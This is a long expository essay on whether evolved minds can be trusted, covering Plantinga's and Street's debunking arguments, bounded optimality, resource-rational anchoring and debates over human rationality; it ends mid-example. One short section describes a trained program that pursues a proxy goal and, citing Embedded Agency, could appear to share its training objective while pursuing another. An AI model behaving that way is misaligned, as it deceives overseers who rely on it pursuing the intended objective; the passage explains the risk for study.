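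In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted that in the preliminary argument he had confused the probability of R by itself with its probability given everything else we know. He replied to four of Fitelson and Sober's objections and maintained that the error didn't affect the main argument. He was right about that, because the main argument doesn't use the mistaken figure. But it raises a similar question. Why should naturalists judge R only by N and E when they know so much else? In the 2002 collection, Richard Otte suggested that they should also take their experience into account. Plantinga answered that once they have a defeater for R, further experience can't remove it. This helps him only if N and E produce a defeater in the first place.

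Fitelson and Sober suspect that many naturalists accept naturalism and evolutionary theory because they already trust their own faculties. Plantinga himself had proposed that a belief cannot defeat the belief from which it gets its warrant. If so, naturalism and evolutionary theory cannot defeat these people's belief that their faculties are reliable.

They also question whether a person who gives up R must give up all their other beliefs. Someone who no longer claims that at least 90 percent of their beliefs are true may still think that at least half are. Plantinga told another critic, James Van Cleve, that if you have an undefeated defeater for the reliability of a source, you have a defeater for any belief that you think comes only from that source. This rule is plausible if the source is no better than guessing. But if a thermometer is right four times out of five, its readings are still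 useful, though its owner should be less confident in them. Plantinga's argument therefore requires something close to his claim that each belief is as likely false as true.

### Doubting one kind of belief

Other philosophers use evolution to cast doubt on only one kind of belief. The best-known example is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which concerns beliefs about what is valuable, including moral beliefs.

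Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Realists must explain how evolutionary pressures relate to these independent truths. If there is no relation, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

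Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who were good at detecting moral truths. Street answers that there is a simpler biological explanation. Parents who felt bound to care for their children did so, and the children survived. This explanation works whether or not there is an independent moral truth about what parents owe. By contrast, it is hard to leave real tigers out of an explanation of why believing one was nearby helped our ancestors.

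Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, not that nothing is valuable. Richard Joyce uses a similar evolutionary account to argue that our moral beliefs lack justification.

These arguments avoid undermining themselves in the way an argument against all our beliefs might, because their main premises are about biology, and a person can doubt their moral beliefs while still trusting their beliefs about biology. But they can still run into trouble if they assume that people ought to give up a belief when its origins are suspect. That is a claim about what people have reason to do, so a sceptic about all such claims could not rely on it. Street's conclusion avoids this problem because it allows such claims to be true, provided that their truth depends on our attitudes.

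Realists have also replied that if survival is usually good, selection for survival would have pushed our values roughly in the right direction. This reply assumes that survival is usually good, which is one of the value judgements in question. Street's supporters consider this circular, while realists answer that nobody can judge whether our values are mistaken without some idea of which values are correct.

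Plantinga also has a narrower version of his argument, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Plantinga's EAAN revisited*. It concerns only whether our faculties are reliable about metaphysics, meaning questions about the basic nature of reality. This version is more plausible in one way, since false ideas about metaphysics would rarely have killed anyone. It still threatens naturalism, which is a metaphysical belief, but not our beliefs about tigers. However, Plantinga's reasons for thinking this reliability improbable depend on claims about what beliefs are and whether their content can cause anything. Those claims look metaphysical too, so a naturalist who accepts the conclusion would have to doubt the reasons for it.

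### Can anyone believe a total debunking argument?

A naturalist who finds the full argument convincing must give up every belief, including the belief that the argument is sound. But the argument was their only reason for doubting their faculties. If they trust those faculties again, the argument will look convincing again and the doubt will return.

Plantinga quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by taking his own word for it. Plantinga takes this to show that nobody who distrusts their faculties can argue their way back to trusting them. But it would be just as odd to believe a man who says he always lies, and a naturalist who comes to distrust their own reasoning because of an argument that relies on it is doing much the same thing.

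Plantinga can, however, present the argument as a test of whether certain beliefs fit together, which does not require anyone to go on believing its conclusion about themselves. We begin by trusting our faculties, add N and E, and find that this trust no longer makes sense. Someone who rejects N can accept every step without contradiction. William Talbott, another contributor to the 2002 collection, replied that our faculties may properly judge themselves reliable on all the evidence when there is no other basis for judging them unreliable. Plantinga continued the dispute in *It's No Illusion!*, insisting that the naturalist's defeat is real.

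Even if this test succeeds, it does not settle which belief a naturalist should abandon. Cross argues that a naturalist who was truly convinced could not rationally move to the opposite view, since the reasoning that led there would also be in doubt. Someone who is not yet convinced can compare how sure they are of each belief involved. Their trust in their eyes and the evidence for evolution are both much stronger than the support for Plantinga's estimate of how likely reliable faculties were, or for his principle that such an estimate defeats R. If the beliefs cannot all be true, it is reasonable to give up one of the weaker ones.

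Fitelson and Sober think that evolution gives us a reason to be humble about scientific theories, including the theory of evolution, although some methods of reasoning may be as useful in quantum physics as in avoiding tigers. A person can consistently hold this kind of doubt, unlike total distrust. Someone who thinks that one in five of their theoretical beliefs is false can still accept the reasoning that led them to think so, with somewhat less confidence, but they couldn't accept it if they thought their reasoning was no better than guessing.

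## Optimality relative to a mind's own limits

Arguments for and against trusting evolved minds both depend on how many of a mind's beliefs are true. By the standard of bounded optimality, however, a mind can reason as well as possible and still make many mistakes, if avoiding them is not worth the extra thought.

### Simon's complaint

A perfectly rational agent considers its options, works out their consequences and picks the act with the highest expected value. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1953) argued that real people can only approximate this extremely crudely. His favourite example was chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he pointed out that a player who checked every line of play would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Expert players seldom consider as many as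 100 branches before moving. They recognise patterns from earlier games, look at a few promising moves and stop when they find one that is good enough.

Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. A person selling a house, for example, might decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises the threshold if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. The seller never has to work out the probability of every possible future offer.

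In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the right way to reach a goal in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If the goal is to meet certain nutritional needs at the lowest cost, only the cheapest diet that meets them is substantively rational, but a shopper who cannot calculate that diet may still have a sensible procedure for getting close to it. Simon argued that for most real problems, no procedure a person can carry out will find the best answer, even where "best" has a clear meaning.

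He knew that theorists could keep the word "optimal" by weighing further computation against its benefit and calculating the best moment to stop. He thought this changed the problem from describing the best choice to designing workable procedures for making reasonable ones. Two computer scientists later defined this second problem exactly.

### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate what an agent does from the program that makes it do it. An agent function *f* gives an action for every possible history of what the agent has perceived so far. A machine *M* runs a program *l* one step at a time, and the two together produce one particular agent function, Agent(*l*, *M*). The agent acts in a range of environments *E*, some more probable than others. Each agent function leads to some course of events in each environment, and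 a measure of success gives that course of events a score. *V* is the average score, weighted by the probability of each environment. The two standards are then:

- A perfectly rational agent has the function *f* that maximises *V*(*f*, *E*) over all agent functions.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program *l* that maximises *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*) over all programs that *M* can run.

The world keeps changing while a machine computes, so the delay is part of what the agent does. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the best move in every position, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and under tournament rules it would lose its first game on time. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started.

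In most interesting environments, no program on a real machine can produce the perfectly rational function, but there is always a bounded-optimal program, meaning one that scores at least as high as any other program the machine can run. It must exist because a real machine has finite memory and so can hold only finitely many different programs. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2²⁶ bits, can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs. If the task is chess, most of them do not make legal moves. The number of programs is about 20 million digits long, so nobody could find the best one by trying them all.

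*V* can measure true beliefs, money or offspring, so a bounded-optimal program for leaving descendants may still hold false beliefs.

### When a rule of thumb beats a full search

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 1 point for each second of thinking. It can run a full search, which takes 5 seconds and is always right, or a rule of thumb, which takes 1 second and is right 80 percent of the time. The rule of thumb is the better program, even though it is sometimes wrong, because it scores 7 points on average and the search scores 5. The search becomes better if the penalty for time drops below half a point per second or the machine becomes more than twice as fast.

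| Conditions | Full search | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Each second costs 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Each second costs 0.2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 |
| Each second costs 1, but the machine is five times faster | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 |

On the original machine, the two methods tie when each second taken reduces the score by half a point. A perfectly rational agent would score 10 in every row, because it would give the right answer at once, but neither program can do that.

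An observer who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that an agent using the rule of thumb reasons badly. To judge it fairly, they would need to know how fast its machine is, what its time is worth and what other methods it could have used.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian studied simple machines that run a fixed sequence of decision procedures. They proved that when each unit of time reduces the reward by a fixed amount, as in the search example, the best program is the single procedure with the highest average reward after subtracting the time penalty. This result doesn't hold when the available time is unknown.

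They simulated a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, and arrival times vary. It scores 1 for each letter in the right bin and 0 for each in the wrong bin. It can also reject a letter it has not had time to read. The machine has a choice of 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 seconds to run, and slower networks are more accurate. The assumed accuracy is about 59 percent after one second, 83 percent after two and over 99 percent after six.

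The best program runs several networks in turn, starting with a fast one, and uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished when the next letter arrives. At six letters a minute, the rate at which the system did best overall, this program scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network. The improvement required no extra hardware. It grew as arrival times became more variable, because a machine that relies on one slow network has no answer when the next letter comes early. The exact figure depends on the assumed accuracies, but in general an agent that may be interrupted should have a rough answer ready before it works on a better one.

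The simulation used known accuracies for each network, whereas a real agent would have to learn them. Russell and Subramanian also proved that a learner can come close to the best program for these simple machines. Suppose learning produces procedures within 0.02 of the best available for each running time, and estimates the quality of each to within 0.01. A program built from those procedures will fall short of the bounded optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01, or 0.04. So, at least in simple cases, training can bring a mind close to bounded optimality without anyone working out the best program in advance.

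For more complicated machines, the exact optimum is usually too hard to achieve. Russell and Subramanian defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some fixed number *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program running on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine. Computer scientists compare ordinary algorithms in much the same way. They look at how quickly running time grows with the size of the problem, and ignore whether one algorithm takes twice as long as another.

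Under the looser standard, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. If the real deadline is *t* seconds, the first program designed for at least *t* seconds was designed for less than 2*t*, and it and all the earlier programs together take less than 4*t*. On a machine four times faster, the agent will finish in time with an answer at least as good as the best program for *t* seconds would give on the original machine. But the speedup *k* can be much larger than four for other programs, and a program that would do well on a faster brain is little help to an animal that cannot get one.

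### From machines to people

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies bounded optimality to human psychology. It defines the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a situation as the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the expected loss from using time and mental resources. It compares only heuristics that the person's brain can carry out. The loss includes the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

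Anchoring is one bias they explain in this way. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number, although the number was irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, the anchor, and adjust their estimate too little.

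A resource-rational analysis has five steps, which for anchoring go like this:

1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution. A person has to estimate a quantity from uncertain knowledge, and ideally would weigh every possible value by its probability.
2. Propose a set of methods that the mind might use, with their costs and the value of accuracy. The person might start from a first guess and consider small changes to it one at a time, tending to keep those that make the estimate more plausible. Each change takes time.
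3. Find the method in this set that best balances accuracy against cost. Here that means finding the number of changes that makes the total cost of time and error as low as possible.
4. Compare the predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeat the process, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

A simplified calculation shows why the third step leaves a bias. Suppose a person's first guess is 32 units too low, and they lose 1 point for each unit of error in their final estimate. Each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes time worth 3 points. The first three adjustments save 16, 8 and 4 points, so they are worth making, but a fourth would save only 2. The person should stop with an estimate that is still 4 units too low. If each adjustment took time worth 6 points, they should stop after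 two, with an estimate 8 units too low. People who use their time well should therefore adjust less when their time is more valuable and more when errors are more serious.

### An experiment with late buses

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten earlier departure times, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a certain time would get on a bus.

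Each participant made 20 predictions in each of four conditions and could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent, for each prediction. Participants lost 30 points for every second of thinking in two conditions and no points for thinking in the other two. The penalty for errors was either 10 points per unit or nothing. The researchers estimated people's anchor from their answers instead of giving them one, and put this first guess at about 7.5 minutes late. On average, people's predictions moved about 41 percent of the way from there to the correct answer. For a bus that was 27.5 minutes late, they would predict about 16 minutes.

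| Average adjustment towards the correct answer | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Charging for time cut the average adjustment from 50.7 to 31.0 percent, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6 to 50.1 percent. Both changes were in the predicted direction.

These changes are good evidence that people trade accuracy against time. The 41 percent figure is weaker evidence of anchoring, because the correct answers depended partly on chance. Even an ideal forecaster would have underestimated the longest delays and overestimated the shortest. But chance does not explain the differences between conditions, because the researchers assigned the patterns of delay independently of the payments.

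Participants also did not simply maximise their points. When slow answers lost points and errors did not, clicking immediately would have scored highest, yet their answers moved about a fifth of the way to the truth. They may have wanted to be right anyway, or their quickest guesses may already have taken the passenger's arrival time into account.

Lieder and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure people had started from their own anchors. In a second experiment they supplied the anchors, and the penalties for time and error again had the predicted effects.

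How people get from the anchor to their final answer is less clear. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction. This counts against the older idea that people move steadily towards the truth but stop too soon. In the resource-rational model, people can move back and forth, so the finding doesn't rule it out. But the model still assumes that people adjust step by step, and final answers are only indirect evidence of that.

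### Other habits that may save effort

The same approach can justify satisficing. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each new offer costs the seller $1,250. If the seller has an offer of $15,000, the next has a one-half chance of beating it, by an average of $2,500 when it does. Waiting therefore gains the seller $1,250 on average, which is what it costs. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $15,000, as Simon's seller does. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes resources.

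Limited time may also explain the probability matching that people show in guessing games. Vul and colleagues calculated how many mental simulations a person with limited time should run before each decision. Someone who imagines a single round and guesses whatever comes to mind will choose each outcome about as often as it occurs. When one outcome occurs 70 percent of the time, imagining three rounds and going with the majority raises accuracy only from 58 to about 61 percent, which may not be worth the extra time. The ancestral weather explanation could also be true, since selection might have favoured matching for one reason and people might keep doing it for another.

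### Deciding how long to think

In the search example, the agent still has to choose between the search and the rule of thumb, and choosing takes time. Savage, who imagined the bet on a digit of pi, wondered whether the standard theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he was inclined to believe that doing so would "entail paradox", but could not prove it.

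The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, they could choose how to decide, such as by using a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. Before that, they could choose how to make that choice, and so on without end. If each choice is rational only when it follows from a rational choice one level up, it seems nobody could ever begin.

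Some theorists prove that, under certain conditions, this series of ever larger decision problems converges to a final one, and they call an act rational if it follows from the best option in that final problem. Thorstad objects that limited agents do not face infinitely complicated problems. The solutions can also be unattractive. In Mongin's work, a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the state of the world, which would make deliberation useless for responding to evidence.

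Elster proposed that the agent stop at some level and accept an act that is good enough. Thorstad replies that an act chosen without further thought may not be good enough. Satisficing also requires a threshold, and setting one can take more thought.

His own solution is to judge each level separately. An act is rational if no other available act has a higher expected value. A way of deciding is rational if no other available way has a higher expected value once the time and effort it takes are counted, whether or not the act it leads to is rational. An agent faces a decision at a level only if it has options there, and people may have options only at the first few levels. At a very high level, the rational choice may be to do nothing.

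Thorstad illustrates this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He thinks that their answer and the shortcut behind it are irrational, but that the way they monitor their own thinking may be rational. Checking every shortcut would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for checking them will let some bad ones through. If we called every result of a sensible policy rational, we could not say what had gone wrong.

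Judging levels separately removes the regress from the standard, because we can assess a way of deciding without assuming that the agent chose it by deliberation. Suppose that in the search example the penalty for each second is 1 point half the time and 0.2 points the other half. An agent that always uses the rule of thumb averages 7.4 points, and one that always searches averages 7. An agent that first spends half a second checking the penalty, and then uses the better method, averages 7.7. If the check took two seconds, it would average only 6.8. Comparing these four programs shows that thinking about how to think is worthwhile here only if it is brief.

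This comparison does not explain how an agent stops deliberating. An agent can stop only if some part of it acts without first deciding whether to act. Bhui and colleagues describe this part as an inflexible core. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, this part is the machine, a "fixed interpreter" that carries out the next step of whatever program it holds.

The agent may not have to find the best program either. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most of our decisions, so people rarely need to work one out on the spot. Natural selection does not deliberate, so the problem of deciding how long to deliberate does not arise for it. But natural selection does not try every possible program, and learning depends on limited experience, so Lieder and Griffiths do not expect human heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

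### Can a poor machine be optimal?

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would perform better. A mind could therefore be bounded-optimal and still reason very poorly. For example, if a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal however badly it performs.

Defenders can accept this, because a program can be optimal for its machine without doing well. The definition of *V* lets us compare machines as well as programs. In the search example, when each second takes 1 point off the score, the slow machine's best program scores 7 and the fast machine's best program scores 9, though both programs are bounded-optimal.

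Simon pointed out in 1953 that theorists choose what to treat as fixed. An animal's top speed limits its options just as its surroundings do, so part of what a theorist calls the "environment" may be inside the animal's body. Limits on computation can be treated the same way. A theorist who thinks that a bigger memory was possible can include it among the alternatives and count the extra food it would need against its benefits. This is the right comparison for judging natural selection, which shaped both the brain and the way people use it. For judging how a particular person thinks today, it makes more sense to treat the brain's limits as fixed, unless the person can change them.

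More computing power does not always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If two players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds they will play, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem of Neyman's about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is small enough compared with the number of rounds, the players can run programs that mostly cooperate, and neither would gain by switching to a different one.

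Lieder and Griffiths treat resource rationality as a method for turning assumptions about the mind's purposes and limits into predictions, not as a new standard for grading people. They say researchers may need to redo an analysis if the limits change enough. This answers the complaint that they praise poorly built minds, but researchers could still revise the limits to fit whatever people do, just as they could pick a convenient objective.

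The bus experiment avoids part of this problem, because the researchers set the penalties for time and error themselves and tested a prediction about the effect of each. The method can also show that people fall short of the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way dots are moving, people gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most per second. A researcher could still call this behavior optimal by supposing that people dislike mistakes more than the payments imply, but would then need separate evidence of that dislike. Some critics doubt that limits of time and memory explain many human errors.

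## The case that minds fall short of an ideal standard

A person who takes a sensible shortcut can still get the wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, someone with only a second to think may do well to guess that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Many psychologists and philosophers hold that limits of time and memory can excuse a mistake like this without making the answer correct.

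Those who argue that minds fall short of an ideal take their standard of correct reasoning from logic, probability theory and decision theory, an approach that *Reason and Rationality* calls the Standard Picture. Logic rules out beliefs that contradict one another. Probability theory limits how confident people should be in one claim, given their confidence in others. Decision theory ranks acts by how well they serve the agent's aims, given the agent's beliefs.

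Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and most chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if there is a 5 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller, the chance that she is a feminist bank teller cannot be more than 5 percent. Having little time to answer doesn't change this.

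*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* similarly argues that a model in which the mind only approximates ideal inference can fit people's behaviour very well without showing that they reason as they should.

### Lapses, limits and misunderstandings

Defenders of human reasoning explain such results in several ways. People may have had a momentary lapse, or lacked the memory or attention for the task. They may have understood the question differently, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Or the experimenter may have judged them by the wrong rule. Kahneman complained that with so many excuses available, one would always work.

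The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested these excuses by giving students many reasoning problems and comparing those who gave the textbook answers with those who did not. Scores on several of the problems were correlated, at about 0.25 to 0.40, which would not be expected if errors were only momentary lapses. On the Linda problem, 121 of 150 students thought the feminist bank teller more probable. Their average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, was 82 points lower than that of the other 29.

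Another problem uses four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Students must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A has a 3 on its back. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 3. In one version with different content, the 17 of 214 students who answered correctly averaged 83 points more on the SAT than the rest. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, 143 of 215 answered correctly and the gap fell to 36 points.

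Stanovich and West argued that if another reading of a problem were more sensible than the experimenter's, more able students should have preferred it, and they did not. This is suggestive, but students who do well on the SAT may also be practised at guessing what a test-setter wants. The link between ability and giving the textbook answer also fits with the other students being unable to find that answer, in which case their mistake would be excusable but still a mistake.

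### Whose aims a faculty serves

Stanovich traces many of these errors to a conflict between the spread of genes and the goals of people. He suggests that fast, automatic thinking closely follows whatever helped genes to spread, while slow, deliberate thinking is directed more at the goals of the whole person. Selection produced both kinds of thinking, but genes can spread in ways that do not help the people who carry them, so a well-adapted way of thinking can still serve a person badly.

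Probability matching may once have saved lineages from dying out, but it is a mistake for someone who plays a guessing game to win money.

Stanovich accepts that a gene's interests and a person's usually coincide. Finding a way around obstacles, for example, helps both. He attributes the error in the Linda problem to people automatically looking for what a speaker means, a habit that helps them cooperate but misleads them when the question is about probability. This is a conjecture, but the distinction between a gene's interests and a person's would remain even if the explanation were wrong.

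Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers, which were developed for modern goals such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets. They agree that the methods are useful for these evolutionarily new problems. Their objection is fair if the question is how well natural selection shaped the mind. But a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to understand the risks, even though her ancestors never had to interpret percentages.

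### What training rewards and what a system wants

The aims that a system acquires in training can similarly differ from the objective that training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a program in simulated mazes and rewards it for reaching the exit, which always has a green door. A program that aims for exits and one that aims for green doors will earn the same reward, so training could produce either. In a new maze where the green door leads to a cupboard, the program that aims for green doors will go there. It may plan its route perfectly and still fail by its developer's standard.

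*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that any search through a rich enough range of programs may produce one that itself searches for good actions, but judges them by a different objective from that of the original search. Such a program would have an incentive to appear to share the original objective. The argument shows that this could happen, but not how often it does.

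Decision theory judges an agent by its own aims, so it puts a person's interests ahead of the replication of their genes. By the same standard, a trained program could reason excellently in pursuit of something nobody wanted. How well a program reasons is therefore a separate question from whether it pursues the objective it was rewarded for.

### Errors in the wrong direction

A lack of time can explain why someone adjusts their confidence too little, but it is harder to see how it could make them adjust it in the wrong direction. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim, and then learns something that is twice as likely if the claim is false, should become about 82 percent sure. A hurried person might stop at 86 percent, but going up to 95 would save them no time.

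The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum and three colleagues argue that people sometimes revise their beliefs in the wrong direction, becoming more confident after getting evidence against them. In an experiment that Batson published in 1975, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read an invented news article. It reported that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that the Bible was a fraud. Faith grew stronger among readers who believed the article and stayed the same among those who did not.

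Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers had already published rational explanations of this effect, which psychologists call belief polarisation. In some explanations, people who meet contrary evidence conclude that its source is unreliable. But as Mandelbaum and colleagues had pointed out, this does not fit readers who accepted the article. A better defence would have to identify another belief that made the letters count in favour of Christianity and show that these readers held it.

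Mandelbaum and colleagues' other example is the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier when people lift them. Larger things usually weigh more, so if people were using this expectation to settle an uncertain impression, the larger object should feel heavier. In one version, people see a stack of three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. They report that the 250-gram box feels heavier on its own than the whole stack, which includes it.

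Lieder and Griffiths suggest that the brain estimates an object's volume and density separately, adjusts each towards what is typical, and multiplies them. Suppose it takes two boxes as a typical volume and moves each volume estimate halfway there. It will treat the single box as 1.5 boxes at 250 grams each, or 375 grams, and the stack of three as 2.5 boxes at about 103 grams each, or 258 grams. So a mind that uses probabilities could produce the illusion. But people can see whether they are lifting one box or three, so such a large correction to the volume is hard to believe. A mind that made full use of what it knew would also notice that a stack cannot weigh less than one of its parts.

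Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who also criticise resource rationality, argue that limits on computation do not explain many ordinary failures of memory. Most people struggle to memorise a ten-digit number, although it contains only about 33 bits of information and they remember thousands of words and faces. Lieder and Griffiths agree that limited capacity alone does not explain such failures. They suggest that memory may be adapted to problems that mattered more in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people. This is plausible, but it supports Stanovich's point, because it means that a person who needs to remember the number today is relying on a memory adapted to other purposes.

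Davis and Marcus also accused Lieder and Griffiths of choosing studies that make people look rational. Lieder and Griffiths answered that their review included several studies that found departures from the best use of resources. They acknowledged that researchers might leave failed analyses unpublished, though they had seen no evidence of it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot show optimality

Researchers have found it hard to establish whether people perform optimally even in very simple perceptual tasks. To calculate the best answer, they need to know four things: how likely each stimulus is to produce a given impression, how common each stimulus is, how bad each kind of mistake is, and the rule that turns this information into a choice. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found, in virtually every kind, reports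 of behaviour that was suboptimal under the usual assumptions about these four things.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether striped patterns tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person attended four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, people favoured one answer significantly more than the other. Chance alone would produce such a result in only three or four sessions at the usual 5 percent threshold. People tended to keep the same bias across sessions. In tasks like this, a group's average can look almost optimal because individual biases cancel out.

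However, these biases do not prove that anyone chose badly. Suppose an observer's impression favours anticlockwise by 60 to 40, but the observer answers "clockwise". This is a mistake if both tilts are equally common and both errors are equally bad. But if the observer believes clockwise tilts are twice as common, the odds become 80 to 60 in favour of clockwise. "Clockwise" is also the best answer for an observer who thinks the tilts are equally common but considers missing a clockwise tilt twice as bad as missing an anticlockwise one. Someone who sees only the answers cannot distinguish these cases.

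Researchers can therefore make most behaviour look optimal by varying these assumptions, or make good reasoning look bad by choosing the wrong ones. Rahnev and Denison conclude that general claims about whether perception is optimal are meaningless, and that researchers should build detailed models and test them across many tasks. Rahnev has since argued that anyone who claims people are rational should settle the assumptions in advance, which few studies do.

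*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* describes an experiment designed to separate errors of calculation from noise in the senses. People searched a display for a target, and their performance differed from the optimum by 18.1 percent on average. The difference was about the same however uncertain the information was, which suggests that it came from how people combined the evidence rather than how clearly they saw it. The best model of their behaviour applied the rules of probability, but imperfectly.

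### When ignoring information helps

The theory of bounded optimality justifies simple rules by the effort they save. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012) defend them more strongly in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, arguing that a simple rule can also be more accurate than a fuller method. They call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it.

Their main example is investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for work that included a method of dividing money among assets. The method estimates each asset's average return, how much that return fluctuates and how it moves with the other assets' returns. It then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. For his own retirement savings, Markowitz divided his money equally, a rule known as 1/*N*.

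DeMiguel and colleagues compared 1/*N*, which splits money equally between investments and uses no data, with Markowitz's method and 13 other optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each month, the optimising methods used the previous ten years of data to choose investments for the following month.

| Measure | What it captures | Rank of 1/*N* |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent return | The guaranteed return that an investor would find as good as the risky one | 1st |
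| Turnover | How much buying and selling the method requires | 2nd |
| Sharpe ratio | Extra return for each unit of risk | 5th |

None of the optimising methods consistently earned better returns than the equal split. Markowitz's method would do best if its estimates were perfect, but with 50 funds it has to estimate 50 average returns, 50 measures of fluctuation and 1,225 measures of how pairs of funds move together. Ten years of monthly data provide only 120 observations of each fund, so many of the estimates will be poor. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 50 funds, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to do better than the equal split.

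A simpler case shows how trusting poor estimates can do harm. Suppose two funds have the same expected return and the same risk, and they rise and fall independently. One will have the better record over ten years by luck. An investor who puts everything into that fund can expect no extra return, but their savings will fluctuate about 41 percent more than if they had divided the money equally.

Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, accept that a simple rule can beat a complicated method but deny that such results count against the traditional standards. Researchers use statistics both to show that the simple rule wins and to explain why. A complicated method applied to a small, noisy sample fits chance patterns as well as real ones. With more data and less noise, it does better than the simple rule.

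In one analogy, natural selection is like an engineer who builds robots for a distant planet and gives them simple rules that will work there. The engineer would use logic and probability to choose the rules, but the robots need not understand why they work. Unlike the engineer, natural selection understands nothing, but the rules it produced succeed because they fit statistical patterns in the environment. So a person can use a good rule without being able to justify it or tell when it has stopped working.

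This defence succeeds, because the investment study judged the methods by how well they served an investor's aims. But some of the losing methods used Bayesian statistics, which combines data with prior beliefs according to the rules of probability, so following those rules did not guarantee good results. Gigerenzer and Sturm claim only that simple rules work best in some environments, and that no method is best in all of them.

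### Why no method is best in every world

The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise. Suppose a lamp is on today, and on each of the next two mornings someone has to predict whether it will be on or off that day. There are four possible outcomes. One method predicts that the lamp will be the same as on the previous day, and another predicts the opposite.

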